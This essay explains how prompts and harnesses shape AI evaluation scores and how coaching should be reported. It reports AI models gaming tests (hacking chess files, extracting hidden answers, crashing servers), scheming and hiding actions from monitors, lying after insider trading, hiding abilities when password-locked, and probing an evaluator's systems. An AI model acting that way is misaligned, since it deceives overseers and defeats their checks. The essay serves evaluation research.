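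"Exhaust" is a hard standard to meet, because nobody can try every prompt. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by members of AISI, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. An evaluator could record the score while refining the prompt. If the score rose from 20% to 50% in the first week and stayed there for the next three weeks, further effort is less likely to reveal a large danger than if the score was still rising on the last day.

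### Whose skill should the prompt reflect?

Evaluators often try to match what a realistic misuser could do. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they can afford. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign should match the elicitation that relevant misusers could achieve.

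UK AISI assumes a strong attacker in some of its cyber tests. It gives the agent open internet access and switches off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. AISI acknowledges that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

The objection to a high standard is that an evaluation with expert coaching measures the expert's knowledge rather than the model's. For example, a microbiologist might spend a month writing a prompt for planning a dangerous experiment, listing the steps where such experiments usually fail, and raise the model's success rate from 10% to 60%. A novice could not have written that prompt, and the microbiologist might have planned the experiment without the model. A government that attributed the 60% to the model alone could restrict a model that adds very little to anyone's abilities.

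This is a good objection when the misuser has to write the prompt alone, but prompts are easy to copy. One skilled person can post a harness online, and people who could not have built it can run it. So the set P should include whatever a misuser could obtain, not just what they could write. What they could obtain depends on the field. A general harness for finding software bugs is likely to circulate, while a month of a microbiologist's unpublished advice may not.

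The evaluator can also directly measure how much the expert's advice contributes by giving the written advice to people who don't have the model. If they do as well as people who have both, the danger comes from the advice.

Expert-coached scores can also be useful for forecasting, even if no current misuser could match them. AISI thinks elicitation experiments may help predict what later models can do. In Pokémon, newer models finished games without much of the help that earlier ones had needed. Similarly, a model might in a year or two need only a request to do a dangerous task that today's models can do only with an expert's strategy. It therefore seems best to test a model with several prompts, each reflecting a different misuser, and to keep the results separate.

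### Abilities hidden on purpose

An evaluator normally doesn't know what a model can do, so it's hard to tell whether the prompting was good enough. Researchers have got around this by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. A "password-locked" model performs like a weaker one unless its prompt contains the password. METR suggested running an entire evaluation on such a model as a check. If the evaluation is thorough, locking the model should make no difference to its score.

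A password is also an unusually pure case of elicitation, because it restores the whole ability without giving the model any information about the task. An evaluator who doesn't know the password has to find other text, or a change to the model, that has the same effect.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, tested how well this works. The researchers hid abilities in models using ordinary password locking and a sturdier method based on "circuit breaking", which disrupts the model's internal processing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning (further training on examples) recovered it from the circuit-broken model. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever an evaluator has the access to do it.

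The difference may arise because a multiple-choice question needs a single correct letter, while a program needs a long run of correct text, which gives the lock many more chances to interfere. The experiment's strength is that the researchers knew the model had the ability, so when prompting failed on the coding task, they could be sure that the method had missed it.

Researchers had deliberately damaged these models, which are now old. The result doesn't show how often an ordinary model hides an ability, or whether a current one could do so during a test. But one example is enough to show that failed prompts can't prove an ability is absent. A success is much better evidence that a model has the ability, provided the prompt didn't supply the answer.

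### The chess experiment

Tests of propensity need the opposite kind of care. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research, showed how much a few words in a prompt can matter. The researchers told an agent to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. The agent made its moves by typing commands on a computer that also held the game's files, so it could play chess, or it could change the position of the pieces, replace its opponent with a weaker program, or run a second copy of Stockfish to choose its moves.

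The standard prompt didn't mention any of these tricks, but OpenAI's o3 tried one in 88% of runs, and the earlier o1-preview did in 36% of 123 runs. DeepSeek R1 also tried them often. But o1 and o3-mini never did, which contradicted the researchers' early idea that more capable models hack more.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made no attempt to hack with the standard prompt. The researchers added two lines telling the agent that the engine "cannot be beaten through normal chess play" and that bad moves wouldn't confuse it. Both models then hacked consistently.

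The o3 result supports the claim that a model can hack a game without anyone suggesting it. It doesn't show what o3 does without coaching, because the standard prompt described the engine as "powerful", invited the agent to "take a look around", and gave general advice such as "revise methods based on actual results". When the researchers removed the word "powerful", o3 hacked less often but didn't stop. When they removed the invitation to look around, it focused less on the scoring script and started its own copy of the engine twice as often.

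The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet support only the claim that these models would hack after being told that honest play was hopeless, so they are not evidence of spontaneous hacking.

These results also don't show that GPT-4o was more honest than o3. The added lines stated a fact about the opponent and didn't suggest cheating. o3 could discover this fact by playing, since it never won a normal game. GPT-4o may have behaved well only because it didn't realise that it was bound to lose. If so, its behaviour without the hint reflects a lack of ability as much as good conduct, and a cleverer model with the same disposition would hack without the hint.

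It is also debatable whether the agents were cheating. The researchers told them to win and set no rule about the files. In one run, the model reasoned that "there are no explicit restrictions against modifying files". Most people would understand that a request to win at chess means playing chess, but the researchers left the model to infer this.

Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge that one game can't show how common such behaviour is, and that their prompt was more complicated than necessary. AI judges labelled the runs but disagreed in up to a quarter of cases, so people checked all the reasoning models' runs by hand.

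### Varying the nudge

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but newer work confirms that wording matters. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran another researcher's later chess test, in which the prompt told agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They replaced that sentence with one about showing "chess ability with other players", and cheating fell sharply. The new sentence made the opponent sound beatable and also made clear that the agent's own chess was the point, so either change could explain the drop.

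CheatBench covers ten categories of task. Each task gives the model an assignment that implies honest work, such as a job interview, and includes a clue that leads to a forbidden shortcut. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to the answers does. Cheating scores, averaged over the ten categories, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

Cheating rates varied enormously between tasks, which the averages don't show. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of the office assignments and 2% of the board games. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of the tedious calculations but in none of the software repairs. A model's tendency to cheat depends heavily on the situation, so even a careful prompt wouldn't reveal a single underlying rate. The average depends on which situations the researchers chose.

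*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied the nudge more systematically in a study of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the agent's users want. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent an ordinary task that it can complete honestly. The researchers can add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, a threat of replacement if the agent makes no progress, and hints about how to pursue the goal. They can also tell the agent how closely someone is watching.

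All five models tested schemed to some extent with all the prompt additions removed, and much more when given a long-term goal. Hints mainly helped them carry out a plan. Light hints brought Qwen models close to the maximum rate of scheming, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. Several models schemed more when told that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning.

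Ruan and colleagues describe the long-term goal as the strongest driver of scheming propensity. But by their own definition, runs with an assigned goal test capability, and only runs with neither a goal nor hints measure propensity. That definition seems right. Their monitor treats reasoning about objectives beyond the user's immediate task as one sign of scheming, but if the prompt has assigned such an objective, some of that reasoning is just obedience, though hiding the pursuit from users is not.

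Even the rates measured without a goal or hints are weak evidence about everyday use. The researchers generated many more scenarios than they used, keeping only those in which at least one of four models had schemed when given a goal and a light hint. This is a sensible way to collect situations where scheming is possible, and it suits comparisons between prompts, but it makes the scenarios far more likely to elicit scheming than everyday tasks are. In the formula for propensity, *SchemeArena* estimates r(p) for some unusual prompts and leaves w(p) unknown.

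A long-term goal can be a realistic nudge. For example, a company might tell an agent to keep a service running for months and give it small jobs along the way. The best propensity test for that company would use the goal it plans to assign.

### Telling a model not to cheat

An instruction not to cheat usually doesn't help the model do the task. It affects which successes count and how often the model tries to succeed by cheating.

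The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test records for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who led the account, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. CAISI reasons that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model knew better, and that loopholes disadvantage models that respect the evaluator's intent.

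Successful cheating was fairly rare. It accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, the set of hacking contests, where agents found published answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.1% for looking up later versions of the code and 0.2% for tricks such as disabling a check. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which requires an agent to exploit a specific security flaw, the figure was 4.8%. In one of these tasks, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at answers in at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right.

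CAISI found that some of its own rules were partly to blame. It had never told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench solutions online. Its old CVE-Bench prompt, on the other hand, was too strict. It allowed agents to use only what CAISI had provided, although human security researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. Such a rule can make an obedient model look less dangerous than it is, because the model gives up a legitimate method that a model ignoring the rule can still use.

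The new prompt permits downloading the source code but forbids looking up details of the flaw. It also requires the agent to use that flaw, and warns that crashing the server any other way will count as failure. CAISI now recommends stating "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce", and puts them in labelled blocks that contain no hints. This approach is close to the deletion test for coaching, because without the rule about crashes a competent hacker couldn't know that an ordinary crash wouldn't count.

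Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested three kinds of instruction in games and reports that every model hacked less when told to follow the rules, and even less when told explicitly not to hack, but that the rate never reached zero. Phan and colleagues got a similar result when they added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt or asked for the model's own work. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

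Precise prohibitions may work better than appeals to good character. Bondarenko and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI trader under pressure used inside information. Asking it to be honest and harmless made little difference, while telling it never to trade illegally cut insider trading to under 5% of runs. In those runs, the agent almost always lied about the trade when confronted.

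In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes went outside the limits of its cyber tasks or broke an explicit rule, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Some had considered in their private reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead. In 2025, CAISI had advised evaluators to read the run records, or have another model check them, and to discard rule-breaking runs or mark them as failures.

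Clear, enforced rules therefore improve a capability test, but they can defeat the purpose of a propensity test. Phan and colleagues leave most prohibitions unstated because stating one turns the test into a test of instruction-following and signals that someone may be checking. Employers likewise don't list every way to cheat in a job interview. A model that behaves well only after an explicit warning may behave worse in ordinary work, where nobody thinks to give one.

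### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same simple harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

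| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Counting every cheat as a failure treats Sol as unable to solve the task honestly, when it may have been able to but taken the shortcut instead. Counting cheats as successes credits it with software skills it never showed. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model.

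METR believes that its harness prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer rule might raise or lower the 11.3-hour figure without any change in Sol's abilities. If the rule led Sol to honestly attempt the tasks where it had cheated, METR would at least learn whether Sol could do them. Closing the loopholes would be more reliable, because models often break rules they have clearly read.

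METR instead based its overall judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol probably wasn't far beyond other leading models in software and research. This evidence is a reasonable fallback, but it is weaker than a direct test, particularly since some of it came from the model's developer.

A run that fails as a test of software skill can still be evidence of danger. One of AISI's cyber tasks was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A scoring program would record only that the model hadn't found the answer.

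## How to report the guidance behind a score

To judge a coached score, a reader needs to see the prompt that was used and the model's score without the coaching. AI companies already publish some of this, usually in notes under a table of results, but they often leave out an important part.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's launch page for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, includes fairly detailed notes on its evaluation methods. The model solved an average of 77.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified over ten trials, using only a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Anthropic also discloses a two-sentence "minor prompt addition". One sentence reads "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times", and the other tells the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

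These instructions concern effort and method, levels 1 and 2 on the scale of guidance, and would suit almost any coding benchmark. Because Anthropic published them, anyone with access to the model can run it with and without them. But the page gives no score without them, so readers can't tell whether their effect was minor too.

Anthropic reported another kind of help more carefully. It gave a separate score of 82.0% for a setup in which the model made several attempts at each problem and a scoring model chose the best, so readers can see how much the extra attempts raised the score. With a second score for the prompt without the two sentences, readers could have seen the effect of the prompt as well.

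The notes on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, are less complete. For the airline and telecom cases, Anthropic used level 4 coaching, adding text to the agent's policy to address Claude's "known failure modes when using the vanilla prompt". The page gives neither the added text nor the scores without it.

Anthropic also changed the prompt of the simulated telecom customer, who had sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. This looks more like repairing the test than coaching the agent, because an agent can't finish the job if the customer hangs up too early. But every model in the comparison should take the repaired test. Anthropic took its rivals' scores from the rivals' announcements and public leaderboards, so those models were presumably tested with the original customer prompt.

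Other developers' disclosures from 2025 have different gaps:

| Result | What the developer published about the prompt | Score without the coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified | The two added sentences | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on τ²-bench | The purpose of the additions | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified | The full prompt | A gain of "close to 20%" from three reminders, with no starting score |
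| Gemini Deep Think at the Mathematical Olympiad | That it contained general hints | Not given |

Outsiders can repeat the two SWE-bench tests with the same wording, but not the other two tests. These examples are about a year old or more, so they don't show what the companies disclose about their newest models. Companies can report both scores, as Anthropic did in March 2025 for its small airline test of the "think" tool.

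### One agent for every model

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard relies less on developers' footnotes because its researchers run many models in the same agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results from a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in an agent designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% in the first agent and 12% in the second.

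Each model scored 34 points lower with the general-purpose agent, but Claude led by 22 points with both agents. The choice of agent therefore didn't affect which model looked better, but it greatly changed how many bugs Claude seemed able to fix.

A shared harness doesn't always preserve the ranking of models. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into one general harness while keeping each benchmark's own rules for success. On τ-bench's retail cases, the originally reported scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the shared harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55.7%.

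Both models are obsolete, but the reversal is still a useful warning. GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, so it probably scored lower because the shared harness suited it badly. The researchers' reading of the logs supports this, since GPT-4o's longer replies sometimes delayed its tool calls or didn't fit the required format. They claim only that UniACE makes the conditions explicit and the same for every model, not that it removes the harness's influence.

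A harness can also determine so much of the output that the choice of model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which seven models submitted identical output because the harness made the important decisions. The scoring program checked the form of the answers but not whether they were true, so fabricated records scored as high as the correct ones. The paper recommends that evaluators treat the amount of scaffolding as a variable to control and report. For prompts, that could mean testing at several levels of guidance and reporting the minimum guidance level with the score.

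### A card for the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should compare agents' scores as if they were models' scores without knowing the harness. They propose a "Harness Card" to accompany each result. It covers seven areas:

- execution, such as time limits and network access
- tools and their error messages
- context, meaning what the model sees and remembers
- scheduling, such as when the agent retries or stops
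- observability, meaning which logs the evaluator keeps
- verification, such as automatic checks on the output
- governance, meaning what the agent has permission to do

The card would have shown the memory settings behind the dispute over ARC-AGI-3. But its minimum disclosures don't include the text of the system prompt, so an evaluator could fill in every field without revealing that the prompt contained a strategy for the benchmark. The omission is strange because Zhang and colleagues count the system prompt among the things a harness assembles for the model.

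*Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) counts the prompt as part of the harness. It recommends that leaderboards require submissions to report the exact version of the harness, along with the versions of the model, dataset and computing environment. Readers can use the harness version to look up the prompt if the harness's code is public. Otherwise, they can tell only whether two scores came from the same version.

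### Separating the model from the harness

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from models and how much from harnesses. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one shortened the history, simplified the tool descriptions and added retries. The full one also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

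| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Mean | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation splits it into three parts:

total variance = variance from models + variance from harnesses + interaction

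With these scores, it takes four steps:

1. Take the three models' means (58.2, 59.0 and 57.2). Their variance is 0.56.
2. Take the three harnesses' means (53.2, 58.0 and 63.2). Their variance is 16.67.
3. Take all nine scores. Their variance is 19.04.
4. Subtract the first two results from the third, which leaves 1.81 for the interaction.

The interaction measures how much the benefit of a harness depends on the model. For example, moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 but 8.5 for each of the other models. If every model had gained the same amount from each change of harness, the interaction would be zero.

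Harnesses account for about 88% of the variance here and models for 3%. Zhang and colleagues instead report that the harness has 7.8 times as much influence as the model. They divide the average variance within rows (18.48) by the average variance within columns (2.37), but both averages include the interaction between harness and model. Without it, the ratio is about 30. Anyone who publishes such a ratio should say how they calculated it.

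The choice of models matters even more. Zhang and colleagues picked three that were within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, so it isn't surprising that the models differed little. They also deliberately kept the minimal harness bare. They say their ratio isn't universal. Ríos-García and colleagues, whose models differed far more than their harnesses, found that the harness explained very little.

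Each harness also produced a different winner, but some of the leads were tiny. With the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by half a point, or one extra task in one of the two runs. Three of the six ranking reversals the paper counts depend on leads of this size. No combination of model and harness changed by more than a point between runs, so the scores were stable on these 100 tasks, but another 100 tasks might put the models in a different order. In a statistical report, CAISI likewise distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general.

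This experiment doesn't measure coaching, because its harnesses differed mainly in their code. But the same calculation works if an evaluator keeps the harness fixed and changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues regard two models and two harnesses as the minimum, so the equivalent for coaching is two models and two prompts. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Baseline prompt | Coached prompt | Gain |
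|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| B | 44% | 48% | 4 points |

Coaching adds 8 points on average, but A gains 8 points more than B, which reverses their ranking. With only four scores, the table of gains is easier to understand than the variances, so an evaluator could publish only the table.

### Whether a ranking survives a new prompt

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, created a benchmark of how well chatbots support their users' control over their own lives. It checks, for example, whether a chatbot asks for missing information and whether it leaves important decisions to the user. In a test added with 2026 models, the researchers changed only the system prompt. They gave nine models 600 questions each under four conditions:

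- no system prompt
- a request to be "helpful, accurate, and respectful"
- a request to support the user's autonomy
- a request to follow instructions directly, without unnecessary caveats or follow-up questions

| Model | No system prompt | Helpful | Autonomy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3% | 69.1% | 83.2% | 66.3% |
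| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 47.7% | 56.7% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6% | 45.5% | 50.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 39.9% | 48.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 34.1% | 38.9% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.9% | 30.9% | 41.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9% | 30.3% | 43.1% | 28.6% |

Every model scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct prompt. The difference between the two scores ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Claude models still scored at least 21.4 points higher than every other model in every condition. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this gap doesn't depend on testing without a system prompt.

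That conclusion seems right, but the exact ranking was less stable. Opus took first place from Sonnet with the autonomy prompt, and GLM-5.1 overtook Gemini with the direct one. Two models switch places when the lower-scoring one gains enough more from a prompt to close the gap between them. Compared with no system prompt, the autonomy prompt added between 5.4 and 12.5 points. Because those gains differed by at most about 7 points, the prompt could overturn a lead of up to that size, but it couldn't overturn a lead of 27 points.

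Coaching can help some agents much more than others. The expert skills in SkillsBench raised GLM 5.1's score by over 20 points more than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, a difference that could reverse a 20-point lead. PaperBench's second harness reversed the order of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rankings are most likely to change when the scores are close or when the advice corrects a fault that only some of the models have.

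A prompt can also come close to stating the behaviour that the evaluation measures. The autonomy prompt told models not to take control of important decisions, and one of the benchmark's six categories tests exactly that. In that category, models scored an average of 30.1 points higher with the autonomy prompt than with the direct prompt, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 51.4 points higher. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores partly reflect the models' ability to follow the instruction rather than how they would behave without it. An evaluator who adds such an instruction should report the result as evidence about instructed behaviour.

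### The best of ten prompts

Evaluators who try many prompts need to disclose the others as well as the one that scored best. Suppose a model would solve 50% of tasks in the long run with any of ten prompts. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so it wouldn't be unusual for a prompt to score 55% or more by chance. An evaluator who publishes only the highest of the ten scores will usually overstate how well the model does.

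For equally good prompts with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected result is:

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

The multiplier c depends only on the number of prompts. With a standard error of 5 points, the bias is:

| Prompts tried | c | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
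| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |

An evaluator who tries ten prompts and keeps the best score would report about 57.7% on average for a model whose true score is 50%. If the baseline prompt was tested only once, coaching would appear to add 7.7 points even though it had no effect. A developer that tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's gives its own model the same unearned advantage.

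In practice the bias is usually smaller, because evaluators test all the prompts on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every prompt's score goes up, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. When the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

overstatement = c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.75, the overstatement for ten prompts falls by half, to just under 4 points. Luck that all the prompts share doesn't affect which one wins, but it still adds to the uncertainty of the final score. The bias also tends to be smaller when one prompt is much better than the others, since it would probably win without luck.

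The reported number of prompts tried should include early drafts and versions written by a program. A developer who edits one prompt fifty times, keeping each change only if the score rises, may feel they have tested a single prompt, even though each of the fifty edits could have raised the score by chance. An automatic prompt optimiser can easily test more versions than that, so its best score on the tasks used for the search is especially unreliable.

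#### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose the prompt on development tasks and score it on separate test tasks, as METR recommends for tests of dangerous abilities. The test tasks don't affect which prompt is chosen, so luck on them is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Rerunning the chosen prompt on the original tasks is less effective. It averages out the model's randomness, but the prompt may have been chosen because it suited those tasks.

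In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES calls the failure to separate these sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for a first look at the model's behaviour, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators shouldn't look at the final set until they finish tuning. They should also record every setting they tried, including rejected ones, and why they made each change.

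Those proportions leave very few tasks for the final score when a benchmark is small. With 80 tasks, 25% is 20, which gives a standard error of about 11 points for a model that solves half of them. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks as more important. Tuning on a small set and keeping most of the tasks for the final comparison would often be a better way to measure a modest gain from coaching.

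The final set also becomes part of the tuning if an evaluator sees a disappointing score on it and then writes another prompt. The evaluator then needs new tasks or should at least disclose the earlier attempt. Preregistering the plan, as Starace did for his GAIA study, makes the earlier attempt harder to hide.

The United States is drafting related guidance. NIST announced the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations and report the results. The NAAIMES guidance from July 2026 still links to the draft version. The draft is voluntary, so a company can disclose less without breaking any rule in either document.

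### A reporting form

Finally, a score needs a short record of the guidance behind it. The example below is for an invented agent that matches a company's bank transactions with its accounts. The developer used 100 of 300 tasks to choose a prompt and kept the other 200 for the final comparison.

The best coached prompt raised the score from 42% to 58% on the tuning tasks, a gain of 16 points, but from 41% to 52% on the held-out tasks, a gain of 11. A launch page that showed only the 58% would make the agent look better than it is on new tasks.

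The uncertainty of the gain depends on the tasks where the two prompts gave different results. In the held-out set, the agent solved 38 tasks only with coaching and 16 only without it. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of tasks, then:

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This comes to 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 4 to 18 points. Coaching probably helped, but the benefit could be much smaller or larger than 11 points.

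Some developers will have good reasons not to publish a prompt, for example if it contains expert advice on a dangerous experiment. They could show the prompt to an independent evaluator and publish everything else on the form. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's description of the prompt, but they would still know how much it changed the score.

| Item | Entry for the invented agent |
|---|---|
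| Full prompt text | Baseline: "Match each bank transaction with an entry in the accounts. Make one tool call per reply." Added coaching: "Keep going until you have matched or explained every transaction. Before you report a missing entry, check whether the bank deducted a fee." |
| Guidance level | 4, because the developer added the sentence about fees after studying the agent's mistakes |
| Author and tasks seen | The agent's developer, who read 60 failed runs from the tuning set and saw none of the held-out tasks |
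| Number of prompts tried | 10 coached prompts, including drafts, all on the 100 tuning tasks |
| Tuning result | 42% with the baseline prompt, 58% with the best coached prompt |
| Held-out result | 41% with the baseline prompt, 52% with the same coached prompt, one run per task |
| Uncertainty | Gain of 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 18 |
| Cost | $0.40 per task with the baseline prompt and $0.55 with coaching, plus about $550 to test the 10 coached prompts |
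| Human help during the run | None |
| Claim the score supports | With this prompt, the agent correctly handles about half of the tasks of this kind. The score doesn't show that the model would think of checking for fees by itself, or that it is better than another model. |
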